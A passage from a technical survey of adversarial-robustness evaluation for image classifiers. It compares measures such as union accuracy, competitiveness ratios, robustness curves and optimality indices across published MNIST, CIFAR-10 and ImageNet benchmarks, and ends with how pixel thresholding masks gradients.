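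The constant also depends on which attacks a classifier was trained against. One model on the leaderboard had no adversarial training, so its only possible t is "no attack", and few attacks are close to that in strength. Its constant is 1.75, and would be zero if α were 1%. A constant this low doesn't mean the model is hundreds of times more stable than the others. The MultiRobustBench website advises comparing constants only between defences that share a training threat model.

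Among the CIFAR-10 models trained against all three norms, the constants are 1,803 for MSD, 2,145 for MAX and 2,502 for AVG. The order is the same as for union accuracy under the 15 MNIST attacks, but this may be a coincidence because the denominators are probably small.

### What the benchmark found

Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack:

- L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations
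- StAdv, which shifts each pixel by a small distance, and elastic attacks, which do the same with smoother movements
- ReColor, which alters colours
- two JPEG attacks, which alter the numbers in the compressed version of an image and limit the change in L1 or L-infinity
- LPIPS attacks, which limit the change in another network's internal features, a distance that tracks human perception better than the norms do

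Each attack type has 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks per model. The researchers used a binary search to find the smallest strength that fooled the model on each image. They calculated the accuracy at every strength from these results instead of running each strength separately.

To save time, Dai and colleagues ran only two parts of AutoAttack for the three norms, the targeted versions of APGD and FAB. Both attacks use gradients, so the researchers accept only deterministic models with nonzero gradients and warn that their results may be inaccurate for others. Nonzero gradients can still mislead an attack, as they do in some of the MNIST networks, so a version of the benchmark for MNIST would also need gradient-free attacks. ReColor would probably have little to change in greyscale digits, but the spatial attacks should still work.

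The best average competitiveness ratio was 67.76. The best worst-case ratio was 3.30, so every model had at least one attack under which its accuracy was 3.3% or less of what a specialist achieved. Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The models did worst against elastic attacks and StAdv, with no model averaging more than 38.48 over the elastic attacks or 50.35 over StAdv.

The two versions of the ratio also favoured different models. The top three by worst case came fourth, fifth and sixth by average, and they had the lowest clean accuracies on the leaderboard, around 72%. The worst-case order of these three models reversed when the researchers instead divided each model's lowest accuracy by the lowest of the specialists' accuracies.

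Changes to training also affected the average and worst-case ratios differently. Adding a million synthetic images to the training data raised one ResNet-18's average ratio to 69.14, higher than any model on the leaderboard, although this test used weaker attacks. Its worst-case ratio stayed about the same. Longer training generally raised the average too, but for networks trained against L-infinity attacks, the worst-case ratio dropped within the first 50 passes through the data and never recovered. An untrained network guesses, so it is right about 10% of the time even under the worst attack. Training removes this chance-level accuracy before it provides enough protection to make up for the loss.

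Dai and colleagues acknowledge that both measures can hide that a model always fails against one type of attack. Their website therefore lets users plot each model's results by attack type.

### The ratio on MNIST

The three single-norm MNIST networks can serve as the specialists. Their union accuracies within their own norms are 90.3% for L-infinity, 69.2% for L2 and 70.0% for L1. Dividing each network's accuracy in each norm by these figures gives the following ratios:

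| Training | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 69 | 98 | 93 | 87 | 69 |
| MAX | 56 | 89 | 75 | 74 | 56 |
| AVG | 72 | 87 | 56 | 72 | 56 |
| L2 only | 0 | 100 | 62 | 54 | 0 |
| L1 only | 0 | 56 | 100 | 52 | 0 |
| L-infinity only | 100 | 20 | 6 | 42 | 6 |

The L-infinity network ranked fourth by plain mean but ranks last here because each norm now counts equally. MAX moves ahead of AVG, which matches the order of their union accuracies under this set of attacks.

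The ratio also shows a loss that can't be seen from MSD's accuracies alone. They are nearly equal across the three norms, at 62.7%, 67.9% and 65.0%, but the L-infinity specialist reaches 90.3%. MSD therefore loses nearly a third of the achievable accuracy in that norm and almost none in L2.

These ratios depend on how robust the specialists are. Tramèr and Boneh trained an L1 network of the same design that scored 78.5% under their own attacks. Using that score as the denominator would lower MSD's L1 ratio from 93 to 83. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different attacks, but it shows that a weak specialist inflates every other network's ratio.

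Scionis and colleagues avoid training specialists by comparing each model with the best of a pool. For each image, they find the model that withstands the largest perturbation, and they call the combined results the defense frontier. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its curve of accuracy against budget, divided by the area under the frontier's curve. They calculated it for 30 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Different models can be strongest on different images, so even the best model in the pool may score well below 1. Adding a stronger model can lower the other models' scores, so the index is useful for ranking a fixed group of models but not for tracking one model over several years.

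### Auto-ART's figures

*Auto-ART* uses the names of both MultiRobustBench measures for different formulas. Its stability constant is the standard deviation of accuracy over all attacks and budgets. Its competitiveness ratio is the mean accuracy across norms divided by the best single-norm accuracy. If "best" refers to the same model's best norm, a classifier with 10% accuracy in every norm gets a perfect score. Values reported under either name are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

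The paper's headline result also needs correcting. The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but in the results section that gap is 11.2 points. The 23.5 points are the drop from L-infinity accuracy to accuracy under the worst norm.

Even the smaller figure is uncertain because its parts come from different tests. The L-infinity accuracies come from the RobustBench leaderboard, which uses AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The listed L2 attacks are Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, and the only L1 attack is the elastic-net method. The paper lists five L2 budgets from 0.1 to 2.0 and four L1 budgets from 1 to 10, but doesn't specify which of them the headline figures use. This matters because the gap grows with the L1 budget and would close if that budget were small enough. The paper also gives 23.5 points both as the mean drop over ten models and as the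 drop for one leading model. The direction of the result is credible, since L-infinity training left the MNIST network weak in other norms too, but I wouldn't rely on the size of the gap.

### Reasons to value stability

An attacker will use whichever attack works best, so a high worst-case accuracy matters, but spread across attacks isn't bad in itself. Suppose two classifiers both have a union accuracy of 50%. All 15 attacks succeed on the same half of the images against the first, so its mean accuracy is 50% with no spread. Only one attack succeeds on any images against the second, so its mean is 96.7% with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. An attacker who can try all 15 attacks does equally well against both, but an attacker with fewer options does worse against the second. With equal worst cases, the second classifier is therefore better even though it is less stable.

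Stability also matters for attacks that nobody has invented yet. If a classifier's accuracy has been similar across known attacks, there is some reason to expect similar accuracy against a new one, whereas wide variation makes the result hard to predict.

The MNIST results only weakly support the idea that a network whose accuracy varies less across attacks will lose less accuracy under new ones. MSD had the smallest standard deviation under the original 15 attacks, and it lost the least union accuracy when Croce and Hein retested the networks with AutoAttack. But AVG and MAX had almost identical standard deviations and lost quite different amounts of union accuracy, and three networks are too few to establish a pattern.

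A simple check on the same data gives a worse result. Suppose the evaluator had never run the L1 pointwise attack:

| Training | Standard deviation under the other 14 | Lowest of the other 14 | L1 pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 9.4 | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| AVG | 10.2 | 64.6% | 45.4% |
| MAX | 13.1 | 51.0% | 65.3% |

Judged on the other 14 attacks alone, AVG would have looked much steadier than MAX, and its lowest accuracy would have been the best of the three networks. The missing attack lowers AVG's accuracy to 19 points below its previous low, while neither of the other networks sets a new low. Steady accuracy is reassuring only if the attacks differ from one another, and the 14 included only two L1 attacks, PGD, which searches for weaknesses, and salt and pepper, which adds random noise.

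Uneven results are most useful as a sign that something is wrong with the test. An attack with full access to a network should usually do at least as well as one that uses only its predicted labels. But the boundary attack, which uses only labels, did better against the L-infinity network than attacks with full access. Maini and colleagues interpret results like this as evidence of gradient masking.

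*Auto-ART* automates a check of this kind, looking for a difference of more than 0.15 between attacks with and without access to the model's internals. Applying a 15-point threshold within each norm to the MNIST table would flag the L-infinity network and the AVG network, whose L1 accuracy is 66.5% under PGD and 45.4% under the pointwise attack. It would not flag MAX, which later lost more accuracy under AutoAttack than either of the other multi-norm networks. A large difference is therefore good evidence of a faulty test when the attack without access lowers accuracy more, but the lack of such a difference is only weak evidence that the test is sound. The check also requires the individual accuracies, since a standard deviation doesn't show which attack did better.

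### Objections to measuring it

Stability can supplement accuracy but shouldn't be used as a score on its own, because a classifier that always fails is perfectly stable. So is one that answers "1" for every image, which is right about a tenth of the time under every attack. That classifier also has a higher union accuracy than the L-infinity network's 3.7%, so union accuracy can be misleading too. Reporting clean accuracy alongside these measures makes such classifiers easy to spot.

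The complaint that spread mixes the strength of the attacks with the weakness of the classifier is harder to answer. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) give a clear example on MNIST in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 images each, with three random seeds for every setting. Three had no defence, and each of the other 45 trained against one of three single-step attacks at one of five budgets.

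The attacks differ only in how they scale the gradient g. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign. The L2 attack adds ε · g/‖g‖₂, a step of length ε. The L-infinity attack adds ε · g/‖g‖∞, which moves the pixel with the largest gradient by ε and the others by less. FGSM and the L-infinity attack have the same L-infinity limit, but at the largest ε the average FGSM perturbation was about four times as long in L2.

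These are the average accuracies at that budget, 32/255 for FGSM and the L-infinity attack and 2.0 for the L2 attack. The ranges follow from them:

| Trained against | FGSM | L2 attack | L-infinity attack | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 53.3% | 38.9% | 75.6% | 36.7 |
| L2 attack | 48.5% | 49.9% | 75.8% | 27.3 |
| L-infinity attack | 19.2% | 24.8% | 74.1% | 54.9 |
| None | 3.8% | 9.2% | 51.4% | 47.6 |

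The undefended networks have a smaller range than those trained against the L-infinity attack, although they do worse under all three attacks. Ranking the two groups by stability would therefore favor the undefended networks, even though they are less robust.

The ranking by accuracy also changes with the attack. FGSM training comes first under FGSM, L2 training comes first under the L2 attack, and the three defences are nearly equal under the L-infinity attack. If each group faces only the attack it trained against, as is common in published evaluations, the L-infinity group looks the most robust, but only because its attack is the weakest of the three. That group loses 17.3 points from its clean accuracy, compared with 32.6 for the FGSM group and 39.8 for the L2 group.

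Ismalej and colleagues recommend also measuring how far an attack moves an image's representation inside the network, relative to the typical distance between two clean images. Of the three defended groups, the FGSM group did best on this measure and the L-infinity group did worst, with an average displacement of 0.233 at the largest budget. They present this ranking as conflicting with accuracy. Most of the conflict disappears when every network is tested on all three attacks, because the L-infinity group then also has the lowest mean accuracy. The internal measure may still be useful for diagnosis, but the experiment supports giving all networks the same tests more than it supports replacing accuracy. It covers only very small networks and single-step attacks.

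The competitiveness ratio partly addresses the complaint about attack strength. An easy attack has a high A*(j), so a classifier gets no special credit for high accuracy under it. Raw standard deviations and ranges don't correct for attack strength.

The last objection is that union accuracy already captures the danger from known attacks. Maini and colleagues favour it because it gives a single standard for methods that make different trade-offs between norms. Dai and colleagues reply that one very hard attack lowers every model's score. Which is right depends on the purpose. Suppose the best possible model has 12% accuracy under some attack and a classifier has 9%. The classifier's ratio is 75, which is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the defence is good. Someone deciding whether to rely on the classifier needs to know that the attack succeeds on 91% of images, even if other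 classifiers do almost as badly.

For known attacks, then, a measure of spread adds nothing to union accuracy as an estimate of risk. The evaluator still needs to find the cause of a low union accuracy, and the individual accuracies are better for that than any summary of them. The L1 pointwise attack stands out in the AVG network's individual accuracies, so the obvious next step is to run more gradient-free attacks in L1, which an evaluator couldn't work out from the standard deviation of 12.7 points.

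## How the result depends on perturbation size

Most of the MNIST accuracies so far come from one perturbation budget per norm, usually 0.3 for L-infinity, 2.0 for L2 and 10 for L1. A slightly different budget can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. An evaluator can avoid relying on a single budget by measuring the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier get each image wrong.

### From distances to a curve

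Let d(i, j) be the size of the smallest perturbation with which attack j fools the classifier on image i. As before, the distance is 0 if the classifier gets the unmodified image wrong and infinite if the attack fails. The smallest distance that any attack in the battery finds for the image is

d*(i) = minⱼ d(i, j)

The robustness curve for the whole battery is the share of images that survive at each budget ε:

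ρ(ε) = (number of images with d*(i) > ε) / n

The curve gives the union accuracy at every budget. The distances must all be in the same norm, so a battery of attacks covering three norms produces three curves.

Suppose three attacks run on five images, with these L2 distances:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong without an attack) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
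| 2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.0 | failed | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | failed | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Median | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Accuracy under the battery falls from 80% on clean images to 60% at a budget of 1.2, 40% at 1.4, 20% at 2.2 and zero at 2.4. At a budget of 1.5, accuracy is 60% under A, 60% under B and 80% under C, but 40% under the battery. The battery's median is also lower than any single attack's, because different attacks work best on different images.

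The median distance is the budget at which accuracy falls to about 50%. It is a convenient summary because a few failed attacks don't affect it, whereas a single failure, counted as an infinite distance, makes the mean infinite. But the median is only one point on the curve. Cinà and colleagues object that neither the median nor the success rate at a fixed budget shows whether an attack keeps failing at larger budgets, which could indicate a bug.

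Minimal-perturbation attacks return these distances directly. For fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses a binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image.

The curve is an upper bound, since the attacks may all miss a smaller adversarial perturbation. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), an early attempt to measure this error, compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with an exact solver on ten MNIST images, though some of the solver's searches timed out. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compared a pool of strong attacks with another exact solver. On MNIST, the pool's average perturbation was about 4% larger than the solver's. This is encouraging, but exact solvers are practical only for fairly small networks, and the error could be much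 larger on a network that misleads the attacks.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that perturbations are much longer on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and that the optimisation problem is harder. This is probably because most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so an attack can move them in only one direction.

### Six MNIST classifiers

Schott and colleagues measured distances in three norms for six MNIST classifiers. Their battery had 22 entries, though not every entry could run on every classifier:

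| Norm | Gradient-based | With estimated gradients | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | One-step, PGD, DeepFool | The same three | Boundary, pointwise, Gaussian noise, transfer, latent descent |
| L-infinity | FGSM, PGD, momentum, DeepFool | The same four | Transfer |
| L0 | None | None | Pointwise (ten runs), salt and pepper |

The gradient estimates use only the classifier's scores. The transfer attacks compute perturbations on a substitute network, then search for the smallest version that fools the target classifier.

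The group built the battery to test its own classifier, which it named analysis by synthesis (ABS). An ordinary network learns to tell the digits apart. ABS instead learns a separate model of what each digit looks like. Each model is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images from a short list of numbers, eight in this case. To classify an image x, ABS searches each digit's model for the list z that gives the highest score:

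ℓ_y(x) = max over z of [−‖G_y(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − penalty(z)]

Here G_y(z) is the image that the model for digit y generates from z, σ is a constant, and the penalty grows as z becomes less typical of the training images. The search tries 8,000 random values of z and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. ABS then rescales the scores and picks the digit with the highest one.

The score depends on an L2 distance, so it can't change abruptly. If the best generated image is at distance r from x, an L2 perturbation of size ε can lower the correct digit's score by at most (εr + ε²/2)/σ². A similar formula limits how far the other digits' scores can rise. Together, these limits give a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the answer, provided the search finds the best z. The bound averages 0.69 in L2 over the test set.

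The other classifiers were an ordinary convolutional network, the L-infinity-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. There were also versions of ABS and the convolutional network that first round every pixel to 0 or 1. The results combine all the attacks in each norm:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L2 median | Accuracy at 1.5 | L-infinity median | Accuracy at 0.3 | L0 median | Accuracy at 12 |
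|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 8% | 0.08 | 0% | 9 | 19% |
| Ordinary, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 0.9 | 3% | 0.34 | 64% | 11 | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 | 53% | 0.19 | 22% | 10 | 34% |
| L-infinity-trained | 98.8% | 1.4 | 35% | 0.34 | 88% | 4 | 0% |
| ABS, rounded pixels | 99.0% | 1.3 | 39% | 0.44 | 77% | 36 | 82% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 | 80% | 0.23 | 8% | 22 | 78% |

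The L-infinity-trained network does little better than the undefended one in L2, with a median perturbation of 1.4 against 1.1. In L0 it does worse than every other classifier, and changing four pixels is enough to fool it on half of the images. Its L2 weakness was easy to miss because PGD and DeepFool gave medians of 4.8 and 9.0, far above the boundary attack's 1.4.

ABS has the best L2 result by a wide margin and does well in L0, but an L-infinity budget of 0.3 reduces its accuracy to 8%. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 prevents most of that loss, because a perturbation below 0.5 can't flip a pixel that starts at exactly 0 or 1. Rounding gives even the ordinary network the same L-infinity median as the adversarially trained one. But it also lowers the ABS median in L2 from 2.3 to 1.3. Most of that drop is probably because an attacker now only has to move a pixel to 0.5 for the classifier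 to treat it as fully flipped.

Some classifiers would have looked more robust under a single attack. The strongest L-infinity attack on ABS reduced its accuracy to 13%, and all the L-infinity attacks combined reduced it to 8%.

The ABS results are less certain than those for the ordinary network. Its search step blocks normal gradients, as Schott and colleagues acknowledge, so gradient-based attacks had to use estimates. They therefore designed the latent descent attack, which repeatedly moves the image 1% of the way towards the best picture of the most likely wrong digit. This attack was weaker than DeepFool with estimated gradients, with a median L2 perturbation of 2.7 compared with 2.4. In L-infinity, the attacks found a median of 0.23, but the proven lower bound is only 0.06, so a better attack could succeed with much smaller perturbations. ABS also scales poorly. A preliminary version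 for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of unmodified test images correctly.

### The same method on all 10,000 test images

Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) followed the same approach in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, using nine attacks and the full MNIST test set. Learning vector quantization (LVQ) is an older method that stores one or more prototypes for each digit and gives an image the label of the nearest prototype.

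The study covers three variants. Generalized LVQ (GLVQ) adjusts the prototypes to reduce

(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

where d⁺ is the squared distance from a training image to the nearest prototype of the correct digit, and d⁻ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other digit. Matrix LVQ (GMLVQ) also learns a linear transformation of the images and measures distances after applying it. In tangent LVQ (GTLVQ), each prototype is a flat 12-dimensional surface instead of a point, so it can cover some of the variation in how people write a digit.

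These are the results for the versions with several prototypes per digit and for two networks. Each cell after the first column of figures gives the median distance and the accuracy at the same budgets that Schott and colleagues used:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L2 | L-infinity | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99% | 1.5; 50% | 0.12; 0% | 19; 73% |
| L-infinity-trained | 99% | 1.5; 52% | 0.38; 93% | 4; 1% |
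| GLVQ | 95% | 2.1; 68% | 0.19; 5% | 32; 79% |
| GMLVQ | 93% | 0.6; 3% | 0.04; 0% | 6; 18% |
| GTLVQ | 97% | 2.2; 77% | 0.19; 4% | 35; 85% |

GTLVQ comes close to ABS in L2 and has a higher L0 median, without any adversarial training. GMLVQ is weak in all three norms. Saralajew and colleagues attribute GMLVQ's weakness to its transformation, because training keeps the digits far apart in the transformed space, but a small change to the pixels can become a large change there.

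GLVQ with one prototype per digit has a clean accuracy of only 83%, but its L2 median is 1.5, the same as the ordinary network's. Its accuracy curve starts 16 points lower and falls more slowly, and the two curves nearly meet at a budget of 1.5. The medians alone don't show that the ordinary network makes far fewer mistakes on unmodified digits.

Both groups tested the L-infinity-trained network that Mądry's group had released, so their results also show how much an accuracy curve depends on the set of attacks. At a budget of 0.3, Saralajew and colleagues measured 93% accuracy and Schott and colleagues measured 88%. Entrants in the public contest had already brought the figure below 89%, so 93% was too high. The gap was larger in L2, at 52% versus 35%, even though the medians differ by only 0.1. Saralajew and colleagues used default settings and included no transfer attacks or attacks that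 estimate gradients. Differences in the test images may also have contributed.

### Where curves cross

At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the L-infinity-trained network is more accurate than ABS with rounded pixels, 88% to 77%. But the network's median adversarial perturbation is 0.34, so its accuracy falls to about 50% at that budget, while the rounded version of ABS doesn't fall to 50% until 0.44. The accuracy curves must cross between 0.30 and 0.34. Schott and colleagues note that a budget of 0.35 would strongly favour their classifier and that the network was trained for a budget of 0.3.

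Measurement errors also matter more on such a steep curve. The network's accuracy falls by 38 points over a distance of about 0.04. If the decline is roughly even, overestimating the distances by 4%, or about 0.014, would raise the measured accuracy in that range by about 13 points.

The accuracy curves of plain ABS and the nearest-neighbour classifier also cross. ABS has the larger median L-infinity adversarial perturbation (0.23 against 0.19) but the lower accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.3 (8% against 22%).

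Göpfert (2019) proposed reporting the whole curve for this reason in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) then proved in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that two curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite sets of budgets with no budget in common, one can construct a dataset and two classifiers such that the first classifier is better at every budget in one set and the second is better at every budget in the other. Testing at three or four budgets therefore can't rule out a reversal at the budgets in between.

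The proof uses artificial data, but Risse and colleagues found the same problem in published CIFAR-10 networks. An adversarially trained network was the best of four defences at an L-infinity budget of 1/255, with 62% accuracy, but the worst at 8/255, with 8%. The accuracy of a network trained to minimise a provable bound on its loss fell from 57% to 27% over the same range. Both budgets are within the range researchers commonly use.

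Dong and colleagues had reported a similar reversal a few months earlier. They tested 16 defended and undefended models, half on CIFAR-10 and half on ImageNet, with 15 attacks. Under gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10, an adversarial training method called TRADES did better than PGD training at an L-infinity budget of 0.05 but worse at 0.15. The usual summaries, the median and the accuracy at the standard budget of 8/255, would not have revealed this reversal. Under the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, TRADES scored higher on both, with a median of 0.037 against 0.030 and an accuracy of 56.8% against 48.3%.

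They also plotted accuracy against the number of steps or queries that an attack uses. A classifier that fails after 100 steps is harder to attack than one that fails after ten, even if accuracy eventually falls to zero for both. These plots help estimate how much work an attacker must do, but they depend on both the attack's speed and the classifier's robustness.

A curve may also show that a defence has been fitted to one budget. Risse and colleagues plotted the curve for an MNIST network trained for an L-infinity budget of 0.1, and the slope changed near that value. Training can improve accuracy at a chosen budget by moving the decision boundary just far enough from each image, which doesn't help against slightly larger perturbations.

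Two classifiers' accuracy curves may cross in one norm but not in another. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve along the budget axis. The amount depends on the classifier's weights, so the curves of two linear classifiers that cross in L2 may not cross in L-infinity.

### Choosing a range of sizes

The range of budgets also matters. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran 32 attacks on networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. These attacks were of only five types (L-infinity, L2, L1, elastic and JPEG), each run at six or seven sizes, with each size double the one before.

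Two suggested rules set the range of perturbation sizes. At the smallest size, a network trained against the attack should classify attacked images about as accurately as an ordinary network classifies clean ones. At the largest, the attack should either greatly reduce the accuracy of adversarially trained networks or change the images enough to confuse people.

To show how testing too few perturbation sizes can mislead, Kang and colleagues deliberately dropped the small sizes for L1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the large sizes for L-infinity and L2. The remaining results wrongly suggested that L1 attacks were stronger than L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks, and that training against other attacks gave almost no protection against elastic attacks. Both errors came entirely from the missing sizes.

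Testing the full range of sizes also showed that training against large elastic distortions made networks better at resisting them but worse against the other four attack types. Training against L2 attacks gave slightly lower accuracy under L-infinity attacks than L-infinity training did, but higher accuracy under all the others. This comparison held at every size where L-infinity training was useful, so it doesn't depend on how sizes in the two norms correspond.

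The distances between MNIST digits give a rough upper limit for the range of perturbation sizes. Risse and colleagues measured how close images of different digits are in a set of 10,000 images. The smallest distances were 0.88 in L-infinity, 3.03 in L2 and 19.16 in L1. The image halfway between two digits is half that distance from each, and a classifier can give it only one label. So if the allowed perturbation size is at least half the distance between two digits, the classifier must fail on at least one of them.

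| Norm | Half the smallest distance | Usual MNIST budget |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.44 | 0.3 |
| L2 | 1.52 | 2.0 |
| L1 | 9.58 | 10 |

Therefore, no classifier could be fully robust on those 10,000 images at the usual L2 and L1 budgets. This limit may affect only a few unusually similar digits, so it doesn't explain the low accuracies of real networks. But it means the L2 and L1 budgets are more demanding, relative to the data, than the L-infinity budget.

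### The attack frontier

Scionis and colleagues build an attack frontier, which is the curve based on the smallest distance that any attack in a large pool finds for each image. They then use the Attack Optimality Index (AOI), from the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, to measure how close a single attack comes to this frontier.

The index compares areas under curves. Each image adds a strip of height 1/n that runs from zero to its distance, so the area under a complete curve is simply the average distance. Let ε₀ be the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. If R(a) is the area under attack a's curve up to ε₀, R* is the area under the frontier and ρ(0) is the clean accuracy, then

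AOI(a) = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − R(a)) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − R*)

An attack that matches the frontier scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0.

In the five-image example, the frontier reaches zero at a distance of 2.4, and the area under it is 1.44. The rectangle ρ(0) · ε₀ has an area of 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92. The area under attack A's curve up to 2.4 is 1.68, so A's AOI is (1.92 − 1.68)/(1.92 − 1.44) = 0.50. B scores 0.42 and C scores 0.46. A ranks first even though C has the lowest median, because the index covers every distance up to 2.4.

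The scores also show why choosing the best individual attacks is a poor way to build a battery. B is the weakest of the three attacks on its own, but A and B together score 0.92, while A and C together score 0.75. B helps because it is the only attack that does well on image 3, where A does badly.

Scionis and colleagues build their set with the step-by-step method described earlier, under a limit on queries (passes through the network per image). At each step they add or extend the attack with the highest value of

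(increase in average AOI) / (queries added)

The greedy method stops when it reaches the limit or when no next step improves the result. Because it evaluates only one step at a time, it may miss the best set.

The pool contains seven minimal-perturbation algorithms, including DDN, FMN and a new version of APGD that shrinks its budget after each success. Each algorithm can run for up to 1,000 queries, and some versions use random restarts or target particular wrong classes. The researchers used 17 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models to choose sets with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, then tested the sets on 13 other models. The average AOI differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between the two groups, so the chosen sets worked about as well on new models.

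They compared the sets with AutoAttack on the 13 test models. The last two columns count the models on which the 12,000-query set did at least as well:

| Norm | Average AOI, 4,000 queries | Average AOI, 12,000 queries | AOI | Accuracy at standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| L2 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| L-infinity | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

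At the standard L-infinity budget, AutoAttack does better than the new sets by 0.2 points on average. AutoAttack was designed for that kind of test, while the new sets were chosen to do well over the whole range of perturbation sizes.

The AOI comparison may be a little unfair to AutoAttack. The frontier comes from the same pool as the new sets, and AutoAttack isn't in it. AutoAttack also gives accuracy at only one budget per run, so the researchers ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below a line, the line overstates the accuracy and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

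### Ranking classifiers over the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank the models at ten perturbation budgets and see how much the rankings depended on the budget. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

Some of these rank changes matter less than others, because the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy at very small budgets and may depend on the few images the models still classify correctly at very large ones. Under L-infinity, the researchers found only one pair of models that changed order beyond the standard budget, so most of the rank changes in that norm probably happened at smaller budgets. The standard L-infinity ranking is therefore more reliable for larger perturbations than the number of rank changes suggests.

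Their alternative is the Defense Optimality Index (DOI), which compares the area under a model's curve with the area under the defense frontier. Since the areas are average distances,

DOI(f) = (average of d*(i) for model f) / (average of the largest d*(i) for any model)

The rankings still differ greatly between norms. The CIFAR-10 model ranked first under L-infinity, with a DOI of 87.7%, was 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. A model that Maini and colleagues trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together was second under L0 and third under L1, but seventh under L2 and 15th under L-infinity. A model's DOI in one norm is a poor guide to its robustness in another, and averaging the four DOIs would raise the same problems as any average over attacks.

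Both indices depend on which attacks and models are in the pool. Adding a stronger attack lowers the frontier and can lower the AOI of the existing attacks, even though those attacks haven't changed. Similarly, adding a more robust model can lower the DOI of the existing models. Suppose the five-image classifier, with an average distance of 1.44, belongs to a group whose frontier averages 1.76, giving it a DOI of 82%. If a new model needs a perturbation of 3.0 on every image, the frontier rises to 3.0 and the classifier's DOI drops to 48%. The older models keep the same order because they all share the new denominator. A new attack can change that order, since it may shorten one model's distances more than another's.

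The order was fairly stable as the query limit grew. It stayed the same at all three limits in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset.

Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save computing time. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new model, because more queries could only lower its curve. This works as long as the established model's curve is accurate. If that model causes the attacks to miss adversarial examples, its true curve may be much lower, and the evaluator could reject the better model.

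That risk is serious on MNIST, because the pool contains only gradient-based attacks. On the L-infinity-trained MNIST network, PGD gave a median L2 distance of 4.8, and Schott and colleagues needed the gradient-free boundary attack to bring it down to 1.4. A frontier computed without gradient-free attacks would greatly exaggerate that network's robustness at every budget. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fairly assess defences that hide their gradients with this pool, but point out that other attacks could be added, since the method needs only a distance for each image.

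The DOI would also need an upper limit on MNIST. It gives equal weight to every budget up to the largest distance in the group, including budgets that let an attacker turn the image grey. A model could therefore score higher by resisting perturbations that no classifier should be expected to resist. If even one image survived every attack, the average distance would be infinite. Stopping the L-infinity curves at 0.5 would solve both problems, and the evaluator could separately report how many images survived to that point.

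## When the whole battery fails

Every attack in a battery can miss the same adversarial examples, and adding more attacks of a similar kind will still leave union accuracy too high. This can easily happen on MNIST because most of its pixels are almost exactly black or white. A network can resist small changes by rounding each pixel, and rounding also removes the gradients that most attacks follow.

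### One pixel and a threshold

Suppose a network begins by applying this threshold to a pixel x:

T(x) = 1 if x > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 can raise a blank pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, and T(0.3) is still 0. The same attacker can lower a fully inked pixel from 1 to no less than 0.7, and T(0.7) is still 1. This protection is real, because the rest of the network receives the same values for black and white pixels under any attack within that budget.

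The threshold also has a slope of zero everywhere except at 0.5, where the slope is undefined. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L with respect to this pixel is

∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂T) · T′(x) = 0

so PGD leaves the pixel where it is. Under the L-infinity budget this costs the attack nothing, since moving the pixel would have been useless. But an L2 or L1 attacker can make large changes to a few pixels. An L2 budget of 2.0 is enough to raise 15 blank pixels to 0.51, and an L1 budget of 10 is enough for 19. Flipping the right 15 pixels may well change the network's answer, but the gradient is zero for all 784 and gives no clue to which ones matter. The network then looks robust under L2 attacks because of gradient masking.

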